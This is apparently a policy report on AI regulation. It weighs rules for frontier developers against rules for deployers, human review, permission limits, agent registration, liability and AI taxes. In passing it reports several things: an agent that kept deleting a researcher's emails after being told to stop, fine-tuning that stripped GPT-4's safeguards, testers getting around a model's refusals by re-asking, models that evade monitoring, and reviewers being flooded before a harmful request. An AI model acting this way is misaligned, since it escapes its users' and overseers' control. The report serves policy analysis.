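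Other companies use far more computing power. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra is therefore well above California's threshold, while most of the Claude models released in the same year are below it. Outsiders would have trouble checking this, because the database behind the estimate has no compute figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest.

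A lower threshold would cover more of the Claude models, but also more companies. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress set the threshold at 10^25. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 19 months, so a threshold that only the leaders reach today might cover many smaller companies in two years.

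Better training methods have the opposite effect. Suppose they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations in 2026 would then need only about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. A fixed threshold could therefore come to cover many harmless models from companies that spend freely and miss dangerous ones from companies that train efficiently.

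Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated this. Supporters of California's SB 1047 expected the next generation of models to be much larger. But at about the time of the governor's veto, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Its results improved when it spent longer reasoning, which a threshold for training compute does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

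Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers often train a model on text that another model has written, and a regulator would have to decide whether the work of producing that text counts. It would face the same question about a training run that fails and starts again, or a model that keeps learning after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. States could treat these cases differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever method gave the lowest total. Toner and Fist compare this to bank customers who split up large payments because American banks must report transactions above $10,000.

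California has a way to update its threshold. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to make annual recommendations on the law's definitions, the first by 1 January 2027. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's narrow scope but warns that its value depends on keeping the definition of "frontier" current. Regular updates would help if the threshold became too low or too high, but they would help less if training compute were no longer a good indicator of which models were dangerous.

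### Whether another test of the model would be better

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. Companies would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would at least depend on something a model can do, rather than the effort that went into it.

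Kaplan welcomed the proposal but showed why loss alone would be a poor guide. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. These scores come from different test set-ups, so the exact gaps may not mean much. But Kaplan reasonably worries that if a rule limited only the earlier stage, developers would do more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks.

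Anthropic proposes combining several tests instead. Evaluators would measure what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next model. These tests relate much more directly to sudden loss of control than a count of operations does. A model that can evade monitoring and does most of its developer's research is a concern even if it was cheap to train.

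Ability tests would still be an awkward way to decide which companies the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if discovering a dangerous trait brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. The Sanders and Casar bill would make this incentive particularly strong, because a developer that found a precursor trait would learn that its own system was illegal. A government could send in outside testers, but it would first have to decide which companies to test. Ability tests therefore work better as a duty for companies that the law already covers.

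### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating whole companies instead. For example, the rules could cover any company that spent $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the past calendar year or plans to in the current one. Anthropic would presumably be covered even if each Claude model used very little computing power. They expect a spending threshold to need changing less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. Legislators can also follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

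They compare frontier developers to banks. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, which makes sense because a drug takes years to develop and a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank offers its services continuously, and a failure in its internal procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI service is more like the bank's product, because its developer keeps changing it, attackers keep finding new ways to trick it, and a fault can affect hundreds of millions of users at once.

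This contrast is slightly overstated, since drug regulators also inspect factories and monitor medicines after approval. It does explain why testing a model once, before release, would not be enough. But small banks have regulators too, so the comparison with banks supports strict rules for the largest developers and lighter ones for others, which is broader than frontier-only regulation.

A rule that applies to companies can also address dangers that no single model creates. Suppose a developer has one model that is very capable of acting on its own but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. Each might pass a safety test even though the two could be dangerous together.

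The most important example of sudden loss of control is a developer using its own AI. If a company uses a misaligned model to train the next model, or to monitor its computer security, the fault can spread to systems that looked safe when tested separately. This could all happen before any customer received a new product. An examiner with access to the whole company would have a chance to notice, but a regulator that read one report per released model probably would not.

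Rules that apply to companies rather than models also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report when a frontier model is "substantially modified", so a developer that updates its models every few weeks has to decide which updates qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead make the company regularly disclose whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. It would also have to disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability, whether or not it called the result a new model.

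A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries so that none of them reached $1 billion. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. Such an attempt would also be easy to spot, because there are so few companies at the frontier.

California legislators have since proposed something similar in SB 27, introduced in December 2026. The bill would cover a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would slow development by capping the share of computing power that such a company could devote to research and by making the company wait before using a new model to automate that research. They support the bill and advised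 one of its co-sponsors. Because the spending test excludes small companies, legislators could set the compute threshold low enough to cover efficiently trained models without much risk to startups.

Spending is still only a rough sign of danger. A company could spend $2 billion on mediocre models, and another could copy the leaders' methods for much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help people make biological weapons, and that rules for the largest companies would then be necessary but not enough. They admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement, so they would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

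They also leave out narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims or recognises faces, and they accept that harmful uses of AI may need new laws. They do not choose between a simple duty to disclose and supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants, partly because they may disagree with each other. Their argument is about where rules for the most advanced AI should start, and a government could accept it and still regulate banks that use lending agents. Toner and Fist also favour frontier rules, but they expect these rules to address only a small part of the problems AI creates, and they list job displacement among the harms the rules would neglect.

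## What dangers can rules on frontier developers not reach?

Even if every frontier developer obeyed strict rules, tested its models for deception and held back the dangerous ones, other people could still run strong models outside those companies' control, and firms could still connect a safe model to systems it should not have access to. Both gaps increase the risk of sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control is a different problem, because a firm can contribute to it even with a model that works perfectly.

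### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run these open-weight models on their own machines, retrain them and share them. The developers can no longer monitor the models or withdraw them.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, tested one model from each of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused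 a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

The simulated network had nobody defending it, so the results are weak evidence about well-guarded targets. It is also unclear whether the gap is still closing. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In early 2026, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months across abilities in general, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

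Supporters of frontier-only regulation can answer that a lag of several months is useful. Regulators see a dangerous ability first in a closed model, and defenders can use that model to repair their systems before everyone has the ability. But defenders have to be quick. In another Epoch test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

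Frontier rules can also cover open-weight developers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models confirms that the EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk apply to open-source models too. These duties help before a model is released, but no regulator can recall the copies afterwards. A government also has limited power over a developer in another country.

Rules for deployers would not close this gap either, since a criminal with a downloaded model will ignore them. Governments can do more by protecting the likely victims. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities. In a letter published in August, he asked governments to support responsible release of models and asked financial firms to make sure they could recover from attacks (FSB, 2026). In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England,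 Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of requiring key firms to be able to rebuild their core systems from nothing, or to take over one another's basic services. A bank would need such plans even if it used no AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour this kind of protection, so the two sides hardly disagree here.

### Firms that change a model or connect it to tools

In the example of the bank's agent, the company that turned a general model into a lending product is a downstream developer, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term. Such companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, or build software around it.

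Either kind of change can undo a frontier developer's safety work. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions, and got past the checks meant to prevent this. In another experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A lending company could therefore make its agent less safe by accident.

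Changes can also make a model more capable. A 2023 study by Tom Davidson and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, looked at techniques such as teaching a model to use a search engine. Most improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. On that reckoning, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold, could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, well above it, without any frontier developer being involved. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026) that longer reasoning, which training thresholds also miss, can add to the gain.

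The law mostly does not cover such changes. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the model's new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning that uses 1% is far below that threshold. Even a company that exceeds it only has to document what it changed.

Practical reasons support this restraint. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows such modifications, grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023, and no regulator could examine them all. Williams and colleagues also found few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm. They suspect this is partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

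Williams and colleagues would start with rules on the original developer, which is also the natural reply from supporters of frontier-only regulation. A law could make developers test what happens when customers modify a model, leave a margin of safety for likely changes, and cut off customers who remove safeguards. This could work well for closed models, because customers usually fine-tune them on the developer's own service. But developers might ban useful changes or start reading their customers' data, and most of these measures are impractical for open-weight models. If harm continued, Williams and colleagues would add duties for a few downstream developers, mainly those that knowingly alter the safeguards of a model the law already covers. They leave aside firms that use a model without modifying it.

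Even a bank that uses a model unchanged decides what the agent may do, usually without the developer knowing. For this reason, Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that developers should control the release of dangerous abilities while deployers have the final say on particular actions. Wang promotes a system for recording such decisions and is not neutral, but is right that the deployer has information the developer lacks. Rules on frontier developers therefore have little influence over how much damage a model could do at a particular bank.

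### When everyone makes the same mistake

When banks share a model, a rejected applicant may get the same answer from all of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the general point that a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once, while faults in separate models stay local and matter less as the number of agents grows. The FSB (2025) had already warned that generative AI in finance depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models.

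Using several suppliers may help less than one would expect. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 imaginary trading situations. They set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. If N traders each have leftover behaviour with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

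(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join, because their independent quirks cancel out. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and the average of infinitely many models would still have had a variance of 0.010, so adding more models could remove only about half of the variance.

More capable models also behaved more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. Ross and colleagues had only seven models, which make 21 pairs, so they could easily have missed an effect of the supplier. But Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. The agreement was strongest among the most accurate models. A bank that uses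 one AI system to check another's work may therefore get a less independent check than it thinks.

Similar behaviour can sometimes help. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders in a simulated market with language models, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. They then gave every model the same commentary, which contained a false claim that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower one. When all the traders were AI models, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. This was a harsh test, because nobody in that market had better information, and real traders can profit by betting against a crowd that is wrong.

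Other experiments are more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a preliminary US Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that AI agents followed the crowd less than people did in similar experiments. European Central Bank researchers found in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) that language models were less prone to bank runs than simpler programs that learn by trial and error, though their behaviour varied and was hard to predict. Whether AI traders would calm a market or upset it probably depends on the task and on the information they all use. In June 2026, Breeden said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for less risky work such as research.

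When someone finds a fault in a single model, its developer can correct it for all its customers at once, which gives some support to regulating only frontier developers. This helps less when models from several developers go wrong in the same way, since each may look fine when tested alone. The developer also doesn't know what share of a country's lending depends on its model.

Another reply is that existing regulators can deal with this sector by sector. Financial regulators have the best chance. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) recognises that firms can manage their own risks well and still endanger the system together, because they may lack the information or the incentive to consider the system as a whole. The British government can also place critical suppliers under financial supervision. But in April 2026 it had not yet used this power, and the chair of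 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained about the delay, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A minister expected the first decisions within the year. Few other sectors have a body like a central bank to watch for failures that spread from firm to firm. If most large employers screened applicants with similar models, it is not obvious which regulator would notice the same people being rejected everywhere.

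Duties on each deployer would also leave part of this gap open. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, compares three settings. A company that runs all the agents in a system can control the whole system. Companies that share a platform need common rules. On the open internet nobody is in charge, and agents that each work properly can together cause a failure that no single company's controls can reach. Breeden mentions one possible response for financial markets, a switch that would halt AI trading across the market. Someone other than the individual firms would have to operate it.

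### A hundred firms that drop human review

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the gradual danger. A hundred identical firms use AI agents, and each pays people to review the agents' decisions. A firm that drops this review saves 5 but causes harm worth 20, perhaps because errors spread or fewer people learn the work. The harm falls evenly on all 100 firms, so the firm's own share is only 0.2.

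A firm that drops review saves 5 but costs each of the 100 firms, including itself, 0.2. Each firm therefore gains 4.8 by dropping review, whatever the others do, so they all drop it. Each then saves 5 but loses 20, leaving it 15 worse off than if they had all kept it, even though no AI system has disobeyed anyone. Economists call a cost that a firm imposes on others an externality.

| Rule | Firms that drop review | Harm each firm bears | Result for each firm |
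|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | −15 |
| Five firms must keep review | 95 | 19 | −14, or −19 for the five |
| Developers must make every system they sell half as harmful | 100 | 10 | −5 |
| All firms must keep review, and a breach costs more than 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that binds only five of 100 firms barely helps, even if those five are the world's most advanced AI companies. The five pay for review and are still harmed by what the other 95 do.

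The rule on developers does much more, because it improves what all 100 firms buy. It still leaves everyone worse off than at the start, and no firm has a reason to bring review back. Each firm's gain from dropping review rises slightly, from 4.8 to 4.9, because the harm that falls on the firm itself is now only 0.1. Developers would have to remove three-quarters of the harm for the firms to break even.

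Safer products might also encourage firms to delegate more, which could raise the total harm. Suppose that at first only 40 firms trust the agents enough to drop review, and each of the 100 firms bears harm of 8. If developers then halve the harm the agents cause, and this persuades the other 60 firms to drop review, each firm bears 10.

A duty on all the firms works in the example because it changes the decision, but it needs enforcement. If inspectors caught only one breach in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 48.

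The best reply to this example from a defender of frontier-only regulation is that a rule could require developers to sell agents that act only after a person approves. A rule for a handful of companies would then reach all 100 firms, and it may be a good idea for some especially dangerous actions. But a firm can tell an employee to approve everything, or build its agent on an open-weight model that doesn't require approval. The developer would also have to decide which of a customer's decisions need a person's approval, and it rarely knows enough about the customer's business to do so.

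The example favours regulation because the harm is four times the saving. If each firm saved 25 instead, each would end up 5 ahead if they all dropped review, and a duty to keep it would make them poorer. The example also assumes all firms are the same size. A firm large enough to bear 40% of the harm it caused would lose 8 by dropping review to save 5, so it would keep its reviewers without any law. In reality, much of the harm would fall on workers, customers and citizens instead of on other firms, which gives firms even less reason to keep review. Nobody has measured these numbers for lending, let alone for people's influence over a whole society.

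### Faulty products and too much delegation

Rules on frontier developers work on product harm, which comes from a flaw or tendency in what the developer sells. They reduce the harm from each system but not the number of firms that stop reviewing AI's work, so they fail to prevent delegation harm, which comes from how much people hand over to AI. Unlike product harm, delegation harm would remain even if the system did every task well.

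A model's tendency to deceive is a product harm, and so is most of the danger of sudden loss of control. So is some of the danger of gradual loss of control, such as the risk that developers train their models to please users at the expense of the users' judgement. A rule on training could reduce that risk for every user at once.

The shortage of first jobs is different, because a better model would give employers more reason to hand whole tasks to AI. It would also give a board more reason to stop supervising its automated chief executive, and a bank more reason to stop training loan officers. In each case, people may rely on the product because it is excellent.

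Rules on developers can address many harms only in part. A rule on the companies that made pricing software for German petrol stations might have kept profit margins down, but a frontier-only law would not cover them because they were ordinary software companies. A developer could train its model to refuse when a bank asks it to steer anxious applicants towards expensive loans, but the bank could describe the same goal as matching customers with premium products.

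In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the largest harm from delegating to AI is that governments and employers would stop needing people. A rule requiring people to review AI work would do little to prevent that. If one reviewer can check the work of a hundred AI agents, every bank could follow the rule while employing hardly anyone, and the government would still lose most of its income from taxes on wages.

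## What could be required of firms that use AI, and would it work?

Lawmakers who want to regulate the use of AI often start by requiring human review, which means deployers must have a person check the system's decisions and let that person overrule them. The rule guards against gradual loss of control by keeping firms from handing decisions over completely, and against sudden loss of control by putting a person between an AI system and an irreversible action. Both benefits depend on the reviewer noticing when something is wrong.

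### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Canada, for example, tells federal agencies that use high-risk systems to have a person make the final decision. Green concluded that people could not reliably do what these policies asked of them. He also thought the policies could do harm, because having a reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame a junior employee when it fails.

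Experiments in medicine mostly support his first point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

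Training may not be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some could consult ordinary ChatGPT suggestions, while others got suggestions into which researchers had inserted serious errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, though part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group.

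Reviewing an agent is different because the reviewer has to judge a long series of actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published this while replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to show people doing badly. The testers also had no code of their own to lose.

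Even a conscientious reviewer can miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents, ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. If a law only required a bank to show that someone ran checks, compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the AI's work was sound.

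Other evidence is more favourable to reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, meaning too much trust in a machine's output, and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts doing something like their real work. Several recent studies reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026) also found that judges often overrule AI recommendations. But some of those decisions may come from racial bias, so a high rate of overruling doesn't show that oversight works well.

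*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies either use artificial tasks or discuss oversight only in theory. We therefore don't yet know how often a loan officer whose career is at stake would catch an AI system's bad decision in everyday work.

A low catch rate has different consequences for the two kinds of loss. If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions and a reviewer has an independent 13.6% chance of stopping each one, the reviewer has about a 77% chance of stopping at least one. The real chance is probably lower, since a reviewer who misses one action is likely to miss similar ones. Even so, if the company switches the agent off after the first catch, poor review gives some protection against a system that needs many steps to do serious damage. The same reviewer would fail to stop a single irreversible action 86% of the time. In gradual loss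 of control, there may be no dangerous action to catch.

Reviewers also work for the firm. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice just as often when the system was discriminatory as when it was designed to be fair. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer might understand that the agent is steering anxious applicants towards expensive loans, and approve it because the bank wants it to.

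### What would make review work better

Some changes do help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a traffic light rating each piece of advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the ratings came from three other language models, and different models often make the same mistakes, so the light might stay green when a physician most needs a warning.

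People who review AI decisions also need to find out whether they were right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person working with AI did no better than the better of the two alone. So where the AI is better, compulsory review could make decisions worse. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same work and found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI helped when people also got this feedback and seemed to hurt when they did not. Such feedback is hard to provide in lending, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have.

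Reviewers may do better with fewer and larger decisions. Anthropic found that its users turned down only 3% of requests for single permissions but 39% of the plans its agent proposed. Experienced users let agents do more without asking but also interrupt them more often, according to Anthropic data cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Requiring approval of every step could therefore produce less real oversight than requiring approval of the plan and a working way to stop the agent. The consensus document also mentions a danger specific to step-by-step approval, in which an attacker floods a reviewer with harmless requests and then slips in a harmful one.

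Reviewing an AI's work may erode the skill needed to review it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has for the moment when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the idea to agents. They want developers to build in pauses at important points and help users catch up on what an agent is doing. They want deployers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue, and keep them practising the underlying work. They also warn that if a developer uses people's approvals as feedback in training, the next agent may learn that actions a tired reviewer carelessly approved are fine.

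The paper bases its argument on older research and does not include a test of the whole package. Practice also costs money, because a bank would have to pay loan officers to decide some cases without the agent. If the law required only a reviewer's signature, the bank would cut this practice first.

Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it must justify the choice in writing and give evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. This might interrupt gradual loss of control early, because people would decide whether to delegate before anyone depended on the system. The proposal suits public bodies much better than private firms, which do not normally submit their software to public review.

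A regulator could still borrow the part about evidence by having inspectors plant bad decisions among a bank's real ones, as researchers do in experiments, and count how many the reviewers stop. Banks might train staff to recognise planted cases, but the test would still be much harder to fake than a log of approvals.

### Limits on what agents may do

A law could instead forbid some actions. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI autonomy in particular areas, alongside compulsory oversight of critical decisions. For example, a law could bar a bank's AI agent from changing its own permissions, and from moving more than a set sum unless a person starts the payment. Such limits reduce the damage a misaligned system can do, even if no reviewer is paying attention. They could also stop a board from handing all its authority to an automated chief executive.

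People rarely set such limits for themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never", and blocked only about 40%.

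The rules did little because people postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. The 16 "never" rules stopped every unrequested action they covered. People in all the groups felt they had a lot of control. But some of these actions posed little danger, such as a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everybody allowed. Users may have blocked few actions partly because they liked what the agent offered.

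A legal limit would in effect be a "never" rule that the firm could not relax. Software outside the model would have to enforce it, since an agent may not follow instructions. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting her emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Enforcement software also makes mistakes. Yan built a prototype that used a language model to sort an agent's tools by their consequences. When the rule was "never", the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category, even though nobody had tried to disguise them.

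Firms could also follow the wording of these rules but defeat their purpose. If the law lets an agent move up to $10,000 per payment, a bank can have it make twenty payments of $9,000. If a person has to start each large payment, the bank can hire someone to press a button. These limits work best on actions that are rare and easy to define, such as an agent changing its own permissions. They work badly on steering a customer or deciding the company's strategy, which are closer to the concerns behind gradual loss of control.

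### Who answers for an agent

Limits are hard to enforce if nobody knows whose agent has broken them. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. It might hire people, sign contracts and set prices for weeks without its owner checking. A supplier it cheated would have to find someone to sue. Companies solve this problem by registering a name and an address for legal papers, and Hadfield wants governments to require something similar for agents.

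Every business that dealt with an agent would have to check its registration, much as employers check whether a new worker has the right to work. The duty would apply across the whole economy, but each firm would have little to do. Governments could also cut an agent off by revoking its registration, since law-abiding firms would then have to stop trading with it. Hadfield and two colleagues proposed the same arrangement for frontier models in 2023, with confidential disclosure to the government and penalties for commercial buyers who used an unregistered model.

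Registration could slow a sudden loss of control if the system needed to rent computers or pay people. It would do little against a system that broke into computers instead, because that system wouldn't have to identify itself. Criminals could also misuse a valid registration. Registration would hardly slow a gradual loss of control, because every company in Critch's production web could run properly registered agents. But governments would at least know roughly how many agents there were and whom they worked for.

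Records would also show what a firm's AI agents had done. Wang wants deployers to authorise consequential actions and to keep evidence of whether each action was permissible, when it began, what assumptions it relied on, who approved it and how it turned out. The record would stay in one place even if the action passed through several companies' software. This could help investigators trace how a sudden failure started. For gradual loss of control, inspectors could see which decisions a bank had handed to AI and whether a person had ever changed one.

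To support the idea, Wang compares official frameworks from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada. Most give the organisation that uses AI (the deployer) a large share of the responsibility for particular actions. That shows governments find the arrangement reasonable, but not that it prevents harm. Wang mainly argues that the deployer should have the final say because it bears the consequences. It does when an agent pays the wrong supplier, but much less so when an agent misleads an applicant, and in gradual loss of control most of the harm falls on people outside the firm.

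Liability tries to correct that by making a firm pay for harm to others. Legislators could hold the deployer, the developer or both liable, and could make that liability strict, meaning they pay even if they were careful. A bank that expected to compensate every applicant its agent misled would have a good reason to change the agent's target. Liability works when a victim knows about the harm, can prove its cause and can sue someone with money.

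Sudden loss of control could easily fail the last condition. A firm worth $50 million that risks causing $5 billion of damage can lose at most 1% of that amount. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large accidents, but no insurer could pay for a worldwide disaster, and there might be no courts left afterwards. Gradual loss of control fails an earlier condition. If workers lost political influence because a thousand employers had each lawfully replaced some of them, no single worker could show a court which employer had caused the loss, or what it was worth.

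Liability may also conflict with a proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to restrict AI ownership of assets and AI participation in markets, so that wealth does not gradually pass to systems that no person directs. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that courts will have to let people sue agents directly, because tracing every deal back to a user would be slow and expensive. The agent would then need its own assets or insurance to pay what it owed. A government could require the agent's owner to buy the insurance, which would keep some of the benefit of suing agents directly without letting them own property.

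A bigger weakness of a ban on AI ownership is that an AI system can control a company without owning it. If the directors approve whatever the system recommends, it is making the decisions even though people still own the shares. The ban would prevent the most extreme outcome but not this more likely one, unless it came with rules about who actually makes the decisions.

### Cloud companies that know their customers

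Most large AI systems run on computers that belong to a few cloud companies. Governments could make these companies identify their customers, keep records of heavy use and cut off anyone who breaks the rules, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The aim would be to stop a sudden disaster caused by an unknown customer, or to shut down a system that had begun to copy itself. Records of which firms run agents around the clock might also help measure gradual loss of control.

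Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI while people are using it, and found that major providers already sell technology that could support fifteen of them. This makes such rules look practical, but a working rule needs more than technology, and the rating assumes that the deployer cooperates and the user is not especially skilled. None of the twenty was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A second person checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly with five, so fifteen is at best a rough figure.

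Identifying customers is also harder when a model is in use than when it is being trained. A training run is one large job for one known customer, while a model in use answers a huge number of small requests, many of them from other software. Checking those requests would mean looking into people's private or commercial affairs. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would avoid the checks altogether. And even if a cloud company established exactly who an ordinary bank was, it would have no reason to object to what the bank does with its loan officers.

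### Taxes on AI revenue

If AI takes over people's work and their wages fall, governments could tax the revenue that AI produces. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax, which takes a larger share from those who earn more. It would pay for transfers to people and for subsidies that keep them working in important sectors. The tax would apply to AI companies, deployers or both.

It is hard for a tax on AI agents both to keep many people at work and to raise much money for those who no longer work. Suppose that a loan officer costs a bank $60,000 a year and an agent does the same work for $10,000. A 50% tax on the agent raises its cost to $15,000, so the bank still replaces the officer and the government collects $5,000. A tax of more than 500% would make the agent cost more than the officer, but it would raise nothing, because the bank would keep the officer. Adding a subsidy of just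 over $45,000 to the 50% tax would also save the job, but the government would have to find the money for the subsidy elsewhere.

The revenue would also be hard to define. Officials can count what an AI developer earns from selling access to its model. But a bank earns interest on loans, and nobody can say how much of that interest its AI agent produced. If governments taxed only what the bank paid for AI, they would miss most of the profit from using it.

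Redistribution would also give the government economic power over citizens who live on its payments, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. Taxes could protect living standards for a long time, but they would protect people's influence only if voters could keep control of the government that paid them.

This arithmetic does not apply to sudden loss of control. A tax might slow AI development slightly by making it less profitable, but it would not make a dangerous model safer.

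### Measuring what people still decide

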